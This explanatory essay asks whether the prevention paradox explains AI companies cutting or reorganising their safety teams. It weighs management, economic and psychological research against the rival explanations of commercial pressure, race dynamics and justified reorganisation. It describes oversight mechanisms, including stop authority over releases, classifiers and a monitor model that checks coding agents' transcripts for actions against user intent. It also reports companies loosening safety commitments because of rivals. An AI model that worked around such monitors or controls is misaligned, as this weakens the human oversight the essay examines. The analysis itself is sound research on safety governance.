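# Why successful prevention erodes the institutional standing of AI safety teams

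## The prevention paradox and safety teams in AI companies

After a road safety committee rebuilds a dangerous junction, some drivers avoid crashes they would otherwise have had, but they never know it. In *The paradox of prevention*, the Australian public health researcher Simon Chapman (2001) compared such committees with hospital doctors. Doctors often get gifts and long letters of thanks, while nobody feels grateful to a committee for an injury they didn't have.

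The prevention paradox is the general form of that situation, in which successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed. Writers on disasters also call it the preparedness paradox, and they usually stress the mistake people tend to make afterward. People see little damage and conclude that the danger was small, although the damage was small because someone had prepared. Levees are a common example. A levee keeps a floodplain dry, residents come to regard the land as safe from floods, and developers build on it.

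Whenever prevention works, the harm that would have shown it was needed doesn't happen, but whether people then conclude that it was unnecessary depends on who they are and what else they know. That conclusion is sometimes correct. A junction that was never dangerous also has no crashes, and it looks the same from the roadside as the one the committee fixed.

### Rose's paradox and the self-defeating prophecy

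Epidemiologists first used the phrase "prevention paradox" in a different sense. In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used it to describe how a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing very little for any one participant. This can happen because a large group at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk, which Rose later illustrated with Down's syndrome. In his figures, mothers under 30 had a risk of about 0.7 affected births per thousand, but they had 78% of all babies and so about half of the affected ones. Mothers of 40 and over had a risk of 13 per thousand or more. They accounted for only 13% of cases because they had just 1% of the babies.

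Most cases arise among the many people at low risk. A programme for the high-risk few misses those cases, while a programme for everybody requires effort from many people who would never have been affected. Anyone with the birth records can check this, so Rose's paradox does not depend on missing evidence. The confusion over the term is mostly recent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people began to use "prevention paradox" to describe critics' arguments that restrictions had been pointless because the predicted spread never came. This later sense is the relevant one for safety teams.

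A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that prevents what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants mend their ways, and the city survives. People often count the Y2K computer repairs as another example. The idea explains why a forecast turned out false, whereas the prevention paradox concerns how onlookers interpret the outcome. Either can occur without the other. The people of Nineveh presumably knew why their city survived. And when an engineer finds and fixes a flaw before anyone has worried about it, there was no prediction to defeat, but nobody will see what the fix prevented.

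### What safety teams do

A safety team in an AI company works to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's models. Large developers have several. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about their technical safety teams. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic named groups for alignment science, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), safeguards and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). The Chinese developer Z.ai named one Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety.

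The names vary a good deal, but most of the work falls under five headings.

Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend and to detect when it does not. Much of their work concerns future models more than models currently on sale.

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Companies compare the results with thresholds in a safety framework, a published set of rules that links measured capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has three tiers for cyber offence. One way for a model to reach the top tier is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human involvement. The risks the framework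 covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

Such tests lead to safeguards against misuse. Companies train the model to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen its inputs and outputs.

Companies monitor models already in use, including those they use themselves. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, described platform safety teams that write usage policies, watch model behavior in production, act against violators and pass what they learn to upstream teams. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it uses a separate model to check the full conversation history of its internal coding agents for actions that go against the user's intent or company policy.

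Advice on releases draws on all of this. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company gives that advice. When OpenAI revised its framework, it explained that the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

These kinds of work differ in how much they leave for anyone to look at.

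| Work | What others can see | What success consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Papers, tools, published methods | A model that does not misbehave |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Scores, reports, a threshold crossed | Someone acts on the result in time |
| Safeguards against misuse | Counts of blocked requests | An attack that nobody carries out |
| Monitoring | Alerts, closed accounts, incident reports | A problem that stays small |
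| Advice on releases | Usually nothing, unless the company announces a delay | A release without a disaster, or no release |

The middle column does not measure the right-hand one. It is impossible to tell from a count of blocked requests how many came from people who would have done harm and how many came from students doing homework. Still, a research group has something to show its managers in a bad year, while a group that mainly advises on releases has very little. If the prevention paradox does weaken safety teams, it should affect release advice and safeguards most, and published research least.

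Tests that find a dangerous capability are among the most visible safety work, at least inside the company, but tests that find nothing can look like wasted effort. Companies also take some precautions against dangers that no test has demonstrated. For example, under its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This cautious rule means a sceptical manager can later say, accurately, that nobody ever showed the capability was there.

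### Mandate, standing and stop authority

A safety team's mandate is what it is formally entitled to do, such as test a model, see its training data or stop a release. Its standing is how much influence it has in practice, which shows in its budget and in whether its objections change plans.

In December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made a voluntary pledge to the White House with several deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that one commitment was to form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month. A company could keep this commitment by forming a three-person team and ignoring its advice.

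The most consequential item a mandate can contain is stop authority, the recognised right to delay or block a training run or a release. Published documents usually show whether a team has this authority or only the right to give advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in 2025 that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Executives and directors therefore hold the power to stop a model, and the people who assess the evidence have to persuade them. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives.

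Outsiders cannot observe a safety team's standing directly, so they have to infer it from signs. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) treats the team's resources as a critical factor in whether AI development goes well, and lists what to look for: whether a team exists, its headcount, its computing power and its budget for collecting data. Computing power deserves separate attention because researchers who cannot get time on the company's chips cannot run large tests or train experimental models, so a company can block a team's work without dismissing anyone. The team's share of the company's staff and computing power matters as well as the amount. If a team stays at fifty people while the company triples in size, its share of the staff falls to a third of what it was.

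There are few good figures on the size of AI safety teams. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The public therefore tends to learn about changes in headcount through departures and leaks. These are a biased sample, because people seldom tell reporters that their team has grown.

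The reporting line is easier to learn. It matters whether the head of a safety team answers to the chief executive, a head of research or someone responsible for shipping the product, because each has different reasons to listen. But people can describe the same reporting line differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carried both a report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and the company's denial, which said that the leaders for each area of risk all reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the work. The disagreement was over whether that arrangement still counted as a team.

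The most telling sign of a safety team's standing is a recorded case in which a safety finding changed a decision. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities after internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's later statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), called the evidence preliminary. A company that slows a model on preliminary evidence is giving real weight to its tests. It is harder to tell how much weight it gives to any particular team, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision. The public record is also incomplete because companies usually don't announce when a team raises an objection and is overruled.

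These signs can move in opposite directions. A company can hire more safety researchers in the same year that it takes away their say over releases. The team would be larger, but it would have lost the authority that matters most when a dangerous model is ready to ship.

### The causal claim

AI companies have reorganised their safety teams repeatedly since 2022, and critics have read many of the changes as cuts. The prevention paradox offers an explanation, which is a causal claim with three links:

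1. The team's work prevented harm.
2. Decision-makers saw the resulting quiet and read it as a sign that the risk was low.
3. Because they read it that way, they cut the team or its authority.

All three have to hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that the work prevented harm means establishing what would have happened without it, and no company can release the same model twice, once with safeguards and once without. There is no paradox if the danger never existed, because decision-makers who took the lack of incidents as a sign of low risk were then right.

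It is hard to know how decision-makers interpret an absence of incidents. Their beliefs leave few traces in memos, testimony and public remarks, and executives have reasons to describe those beliefs selectively. They can also think a risk is serious and still cut the safety team.

The hardest part of the claim to establish is that quiet periods cause companies to cut safety teams. Most of a company's history consists of quiet periods, meaning stretches without a publicly visible safety failure, so most cuts would fall in them even if the quiet had nothing to do with the cuts. Timing alone therefore supports the claim only weakly. A cut just after a publicly visible failure is stronger evidence against the claim, because an absence of trouble can hardly have made the managers complacent.

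Two other explanations compete with this one. The first is that companies shrink or sideline safety teams under commercial pressure, because competition, revenue targets or an upcoming stock market listing make the staff and computing power more valuable elsewhere, regardless of what anyone believes about the risk. The second is that the reorganizations were justified, because moving safety specialists into the teams that build the models lets them analyze risks alongside the engineers and makes their warnings harder to ignore.

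## The case that successful prevention hides its own value

The best argument that quiet periods weaken safety teams holds even when managers are sensible. It comes from research on ordinary companies. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, the MIT management researchers Repenning and Sterman (2001) tried to explain why improvement programmes that worked well in a few firms came to nothing in most others. They spent a decade on the question and carried out more than a dozen in-depth case studies, in industries including semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars. The title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. The researchers mostly studied maintenance and product development, but the benefits of that work, like those of a safety team's work, come late and consist largely of problems that don't happen.

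### How companies fall into the capability trap

In their model, a process's output depends on how many hours people work and on the process's capability, meaning the usable output from each hour. Time spent on improvement raises capability, but only after a delay, because people have to find the cause of a problem and then test a solution. The delay is a few months for something simple, such as the yield of machines in a workshop, and can be several years for product development. Without upkeep, capability falls as machines wear out and procedures go out of date.

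Managers compare output with a target, and the companies in the study nearly always fell short of it. Managers can close the gap by pressing people to work harder and for longer. A working week that is 20% longer might raise output by 20%, but only for as long as the overtime lasts. They can also have people work smarter, by spending time on maintenance, training and the causes of defects. This makes every later hour more productive, but it does nothing for this week's shipment and sometimes fails.

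A company could do both if people had time to spare. But once they have given up their breaks and evenings, any extra hours of work have to come out of the time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this feedback the reinvestment loop, and it reinforces whatever the company is already doing. If capability is rising, the gap shrinks and people have more time for improvement. If capability is falling, the gap widens, managers press harder, and even less time is left for improvement.

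Most of the companies declined, and the shortcuts loop explains why. Skipping maintenance frees up hours immediately, but capability takes months to fall. A supervisor who puts off servicing a machine therefore gets a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs. In the researchers' simulations, a shift toward working harder improved performance before worsening it, and a shift toward improvement did the reverse. Together, these loops form the capability trap, in which taking time from prevention raises output at first, then causes problems that leave even less time for prevention.

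Repenning and Sterman argue that managers learn the wrong lesson from experience. In their example, a company needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. The managers suspect slacking and apply pressure. Workers find two of the hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and quietly take the other four from training and process improvement. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output but don't see what was cut to produce it. They now overestimate the effect of pressure by a factor of three, and the result seems to prove that people weren't trying. When capability declines some months later, they conclude that the workers are slacking again. Repenning and Sterman call this the self-confirming attribution error.

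Workers make the error worse by hiding their shortcuts, since few people under that pressure want to admit they have stopped doing maintenance. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club". The trap also affects who ends up in charge, because companies that depend on last-minute rescues promote the rescuers, who then favour people like themselves. One project leader admitted to the researchers to having got ahead this way.

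The chemical company Du Pont shows both the trap and a way out of it. In 1991 it compared its maintenance record with the best in the industry and found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value, yet its plants' uptime was some 10–15% lower. It also had more maintenance staff, and they worked more overtime. Repenning and Sterman explain how cost cuts like those that followed the 1973 oil crisis could lead to this. A critical pump has to be fixed when it breaks, so a maintenance manager with less money can only cut planned work. More pumps then break, repairs take mechanics away from planned work, and operators who are behind on their orders refuse to stop a working machine for service.

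A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, turned a model of this cycle into a role-playing game that let staff experience a plant's decline or recovery in a few hours. About 1,200 people had taken part in the workshop by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants without it rose by 7%. The difference is large, though some of it may reflect keener managers, since plants were not assigned to the programme at random.

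One member of the team predicted, "As soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away." Cost cutting across the company then shrank the workforce and limited the programme's spread, and Ledet took early retirement. This comes close to the prevention paradox, but company-wide cuts don't show that anyone at Du Pont saw that the pumps were reliable and decided they no longer needed care.

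The same loops could operate at an AI company. If it shortens its safety testing, it can release a model sooner, and usually nothing terrible follows for a while. An AI company would also find it harder to learn than a factory does, for two reasons. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, whereas a plant with broken pumps loses its own output. Factories also have many failures to learn from, while a developer trying to avoid a catastrophe may have none. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, another of the cases, pumps failed more than 640 times in 1991, and the plant was still in the trap.

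But the model only partly supports the prevention paradox. The capability trap begins when output falls short of its target. Commercial pressure then causes the cut to prevention, and nobody stops it because the benefits of prevention are invisible. A manager could fall into the trap without ever having taken a quiet year as a sign of safety.

### Why a stable result looks like no work at all

Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, described safety as a "dynamic non-event". The outcome stays stable because people keep making adjustments, compensating for a change in one part of the system with changes elsewhere. Weick's 1987 article *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* includes air traffic control as an example. Aircraft stay apart because controllers keep redirecting them, so an uneventful hour at a busy airport takes a great deal of work.

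If Weick is right, a company has to keep producing safety, even during a quiet period. Managers can easily come to think of it as finished, like a bridge that needs only an occasional inspection. AI safeguards fit Weick's description because users keep looking for new ways around them and each new model may have abilities the last one lacked. A filter that worked in March may not work in September, even if the team that built it has done nothing wrong.

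In the same line of research, *Managing the Unexpected*, from the University of Michigan, warns that success often narrows people's perceptions, makes them overconfident in current practices and silences dissent, so that small problems go undetected and grow. This warning is general, and no measured effect supports it. Weick recommended that organisations praise reliability, which would make little sense if people noticed it unprompted.

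Prevention can lose out even when everyone knows its value, because companies find it hard to reward what they can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, worked out the economics of an employee who has several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. Take a simple version with two tasks. An engineer puts effort t₁ into shipping features and t₂ into preventing accidents. The employer pays a₁ per measured unit of features, a₂ per measured unit of prevention, and a fixed wage b. The engineer's expected pay, minus the personal cost of the effort, is

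a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + b − C(t₁ + t₂)

The cost C depends only on the total effort. Moving an hour from prevention to features therefore leaves C unchanged and changes the engineer's expected pay by a₁ − a₂. If nobody can measure prevention, a₂ is zero, and any bonus for features gives the engineer a reason to move the hour.

If the employer rewards prevention by a rough measure, such as a year without accidents, the engineer's income depends partly on luck, and a cautious engineer will want extra pay for that risk. In the model this extra cost is ½rαᵀΣα, where r is the engineer's aversion to risk, Σ describes the noise in the measurements and α is the list of pay rates. For rare disasters the noise is severe, since most years are quiet whether or not anyone did the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can then be a flat wage with no bonus for anything, even for the task that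 the employer can measure perfectly well. One of their examples is a factory worker who is paid by the piece and neglects the machine.

They also found that employers should give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A separate safety team on flat pay fits that design, and it keeps product bonuses from drawing researchers' time away from safety work. The design does less to protect the team's budget, because the executives who allocate money and computing power may themselves answer for revenue, in which case they face the engineer's choice on a larger scale.

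In this model, the employer knows that the neglected task is valuable. A safety team could therefore lose its standing even if no one came to think the risk was low. The prevention paradox is the stronger claim that a lack of incidents itself changes what people believe, and a simple calculation shows how much it should.

### How much five quiet years should change a manager's mind

Suppose a manager is weighing two hypotheses about the company's models:

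- **Hypothesis A:** the chance of a serious failure is 2% a year, with or without the safety team.
- **Hypothesis B:** the chance is 30% a year without the team and 3% with it.

The manager starts at even odds and keeps the team, and five years pass without a failure.

If A is true, the probability of five quiet years is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. If B is true, it is 0.97⁵, or about 0.859, because the team was at work throughout. A careful manager who started at 50% would now put the probability of A at 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.859), or about 51%. The estimate changes by only one percentage point because five quiet years were likely under both hypotheses.

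A forgetful manager uses the 30% figure to estimate how likely five quiet years would be if the models were so dangerous. The result is 0.70⁵, or only about 0.168, so this manager gives A a probability of 84%.

The team reduces the yearly risk of failure by 27 percentage points if B is true and by nothing if A is true. The careful manager gives B a probability of 49%, so the expected reduction is about 13 points. For the forgetful manager, it is about 4 points. If the team costs 8% of what a failure would cost, it is worth keeping only if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 8 points, so the careful manager keeps it and the forgetful manager cuts it.

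The two estimates separate quickly:

| Quiet years so far | Expected risk reduction, careful manager | Expected risk reduction, forgetful manager |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 points | 13.5 points |
| 1 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 0.9 |

The forgetful manager's estimate drops below 8 points in the third quiet year. The careful manager's does so in the 85th.

Both managers agree that, if the danger is real, the team cuts the risk from 30% to 3%. The forgetful manager mistakenly treats the record of a protected company as that of an unprotected one. The prevention paradox depends on this mistake or a similar one, since a quiet record alone should barely change a careful manager's mind.

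A less effective team is an exception. If the team could reduce the risk under B only to 10%, five quiet years would have a probability of 0.59 under B, and a careful manager would put the probability of A at 60%. The team's expected value would fall from 10 points to 7.9, just below its cost, and cutting it would be the right decision on the evidence. Quiet years, which are weak evidence against an excellent team, are stronger evidence against a mediocre one, so a company that cuts its safety team after several of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

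If cutting the team is a mistake, the company may not find out soon. Under B, there is a 70% chance that the first year without the team is quiet, and a 49% chance that the first two years both are. The factory supervisors had the same grace period. Even the careful manager would now take the quiet as a real sign that the danger was small, because without the team, quiet is much more likely under A than under B.

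### Evidence from near misses

Psychologists' best evidence on this kind of mistake comes from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one, or a near miss in which luck averted failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly differently only after a failure.

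A second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data on past failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Participants planned each day's operations in a simulation that offered students payoffs for their results, and they could look up estimates of wheel damage. Those who had read about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

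The effect also appears in more familiar decisions. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study of evacuation decisions, the researchers varied the stated probability of damage and still found a strong effect.

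Like the forgetful manager, these participants took a good outcome as a sign of safety without allowing enough for what had produced it. In the experiments the cause was luck, whereas a safety team's quiet year is partly the team's own doing. The forgetful manager gets the probability wrong, but people in the experiments could accept the stated probability and still act less cautiously. *Close encounters*, Dillon's short account of this research, attributes the effect to how dangerous an event seems, which depends on people's memories of earlier ones, and not to a revised estimate of its likelihood. If executives are the same, showing them the correct calculation may not be enough. A manager could agree that five quiet years had moved the odds by one point and still feel that the danger had passed.

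Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterward, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for household evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

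Real drivers also seem to become more cautious after a near miss. Shum and Xin (2022), in *Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, used data from a mobile phone app that recorded driving in detail. After a near miss, drivers covered about 13 fewer kilometres and reduced their highway use by 43%. This is evidence against the simple claim that people relax whenever they escape harm.

The findings may differ because a near miss usually frightens a driver, while reading that a mission succeeded or that a hurricane missed the town doesn't frighten the reader. Most of the incidents a safety team prevents, such as a request it blocks, are also unlikely to frighten the executives who set its budget. This is one reason some safety specialists want companies to record near misses and describe how close they came to causing harm.

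These experiments show that people, including those with relevant expertise, are prone to this sort of mistake. But none of them involved executives setting a real team's budget over several years, so they don't show how often the mistake determines a budget. There is good reason to think that managers are less prone to it than the participants were.

### What managers know from the inside

One objection is that this argument exaggerates how easily managers forget their safety teams. Participants in an experiment read a few paragraphs about an organisation they have never worked in, whereas the chief executive of an AI company can read the safety team's reports, question its researchers and sit in on release decisions. Voters may not know what a public health department does between outbreaks, but an executive who hired a safety team is unlikely to forget that it exists. Some companies also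 act on evidence that outsiders cannot see, as OpenAI did when it slowed Astra without a public disaster forcing it to.

The objection is strong, as the example shows. Suppose that, during the five quiet years, the team discovers something that is five times as likely under B as under A, such as a serious flaw that would be rare in a safe model. The forgetful manager, who had put B at only 16%, would raise that to 48%. The team's expected value would return to 13 points, so this one discovery would reverse the effect of misreading five quiet years.

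A safety team would write reports, run tests and block requests whether or not the models were dangerous, so a manager who knows only that the team is busy has learned little about whether it is needed. The manager would learn more from a finding that would be surprising if the models were harmless. Such findings are probably less common than reports of activity, and even a striking test result doesn't show whether anyone would have come to harm.

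The managers in the factory studies were insiders too. At one company, senior vice-presidents reviewed the performance of individual machines, which mainly taught the staff to keep the machines running no matter what. Repenning and Sterman also describe a team at the Lima refinery whose members had known for eight years that the plant was burning off butane unnecessarily, and had known how to stop it. People there believed they had no time or resources to do so. When the team finally fixed the problem, the job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

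Knowledge can also fail to reach the people who control funding. In the factories, engineers hid bad news, and the motto at one firm was "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution." A safety team has almost the opposite incentive, because evidence of danger helps justify its budget. Executives know this and may discount its warnings, even the accurate ones. The researchers who found a flaw may be quite sure it mattered, but a director who reads one line about it in a quarterly summary has much less evidence.

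So the mistake should be most common among people who have authority over a safety team but see little of its evidence, such as directors, investors, or executives who arrived after the last serious scare. It should be rarest among managers who read the test results themselves. The prevention paradox would be a poor explanation for cuts made by people who had been reading the team's findings every week.

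## Two rival explanations: commercial pressure and justified reorganization

A safety team could lose its budget even if every executive regularly read its findings and believed them. Commercial pressure alone could cause the cut. The cut could also be justified, either because the company moved the work somewhere more useful or because it stopped acting on warnings that had turned out to be exaggerated.

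### How cost pressure moves work toward an accident

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen (1997) pictured everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and the point where the work stops being safe. Rules leave people a good deal of freedom inside that space, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers steadily push for lower costs, and staff steadily look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work toward the limit of safe operation, and an accident may follow if people cross it and can't get back.

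Hazardous plants usually have several layers of defence, which make this drift hard to see. If someone skips a check, the other layers still hold and there is no accident. Whether it was safe to skip the check depends on what other departments have skipped, and nobody has the full list. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, the ferry carried too many passengers, operations managers were pressing for time, and the crew had changed the docking procedure. People in separate parts of the business were each trying to save money or time.

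Rasmussen concluded from court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters that they came from organisations moving steadily toward an accident under pressure to cut costs, rather than from a coincidence of independent errors. If one mistake hadn't triggered the accident, another very likely would have.

An AI developer also relies on layers, including tests, filters and monitoring. If it shortens the tests before one release, the filters may still catch what the tests miss, and the shorter tests become normal. As in the prevention paradox, the lack of visible harm helps the drift continue, but the pressure to save money and effort causes it. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could hold back the drift only while someone kept up the pressure. If so, a safety team will lose standing whenever it stops arguing for itself, however good its results are.

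Rasmussen's evidence came largely from accidents, and companies that faced the same pressure without an accident don't appear in court reports. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift, which shows that the account is coherent but not how strong the drift is in a real company.

### A race in which everyone understands the danger

The people on Rasmussen's ferry could not see the whole risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that developers might cut safety even if they understood the risk perfectly. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends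 in disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. It stops being worthwhile when the gain and the loss are equal:

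*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With μ set to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The formula doesn't include a team's record, so developers that had avoided ten disasters would choose the same *s* as developers that had avoided none. They would take more care if there were fewer rivals, less enmity, or a technology that rewarded skill more than risk-taking (a higher μ). More information can increase the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ still at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader takes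 less care when its lead is small.

This deliberately simple model has one race, one winner, and precautions that always slow a team down. Real companies release many AI models, can lose customers after a failure, and sell some safeguards as features. To that extent, a safety team's results can affect its standing even in a race.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written about their rivals

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training or release of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the main reason, since the danger to the world depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would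 lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone, and tests that gave unclear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

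Anthropic was uncertain about the danger, kept its existing safeguards, and gave up a promise about the future because of what its rivals might do. Its words do not suggest that executives thought a year without incidents had proved the company safe. The lack of visible evidence of danger did matter, because it weakened the case for other companies and governments to act, but Anthropic attributed this to inconclusive tests rather than successful prevention.

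The new policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses that lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about theirs, it will delay as needed until its own precautions at least match their precautions. The first promise closely resembles the race model, in which the leader's safety level depends on its lead.

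The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, pointed to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the pledge gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Their first reaction to the change was negative, but they came to prefer openness about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still feared that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

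A year earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Even with those conditions, a safety team could do excellent work and still see the requirements it enforces weakened because of a decision at another company.

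### Two resignations and a stock market listing

In February 2026, two researchers published their reasons for leaving. Zoë Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI, helping to shape how the company built and priced its models and guiding early safety policies. Hitzig resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave the reasons in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. Hitzig, who does not call advertising immoral in the essay, expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but worried about later ones, because OpenAI was building an economic engine that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules." Hitzig compared this with Facebook, which once promised users a vote on its policies and later withdrew it.

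Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In the resignation letter published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma praised colleagues' sincerity but wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions in an organisation where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma never described these pressures as commercial in the letter, but had written about them at greater length in internal documents that confidentiality agreements kept private.

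Hitzig gives a clear account of how revenue can weaken a company's rules, though the essay concerns advertising and private data more than catastrophic risk. Sharma's letter supports the commercial explanation only if the unnamed pressures it mentions were about money or speed. Neither writer claimed that executives took a lack of incidents as a sign of safety.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, according to The Next Web. Jan Leike, who had led one of its safety teams until 2024, accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. But OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, so the drive for focus put other work at risk too.

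### The case for moving safety specialists into other teams

Leaders who reorganise safety teams usually say they want the work to have more effect. When Google moved its responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind in April 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that this would bring them closer to where the company builds and scales its models. A month later, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its research.

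OpenAI went further in July 2026. It merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (Sina, 2026) describes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff about the new reporting line. The stated aim was to integrate the two groups.

Safety specialists can be more effective when they work alongside a model's builders than in a separate team. A separate team may not see a model until its builders have chosen the data and the training methods. By then, the team can do little except ask for a delay, which makes it unpopular and easy to overrule. A specialist who works with the builders can suggest a different training method months earlier, when the change is easy to make. The builders also know things about the system that an outsider would take weeks to find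 out.

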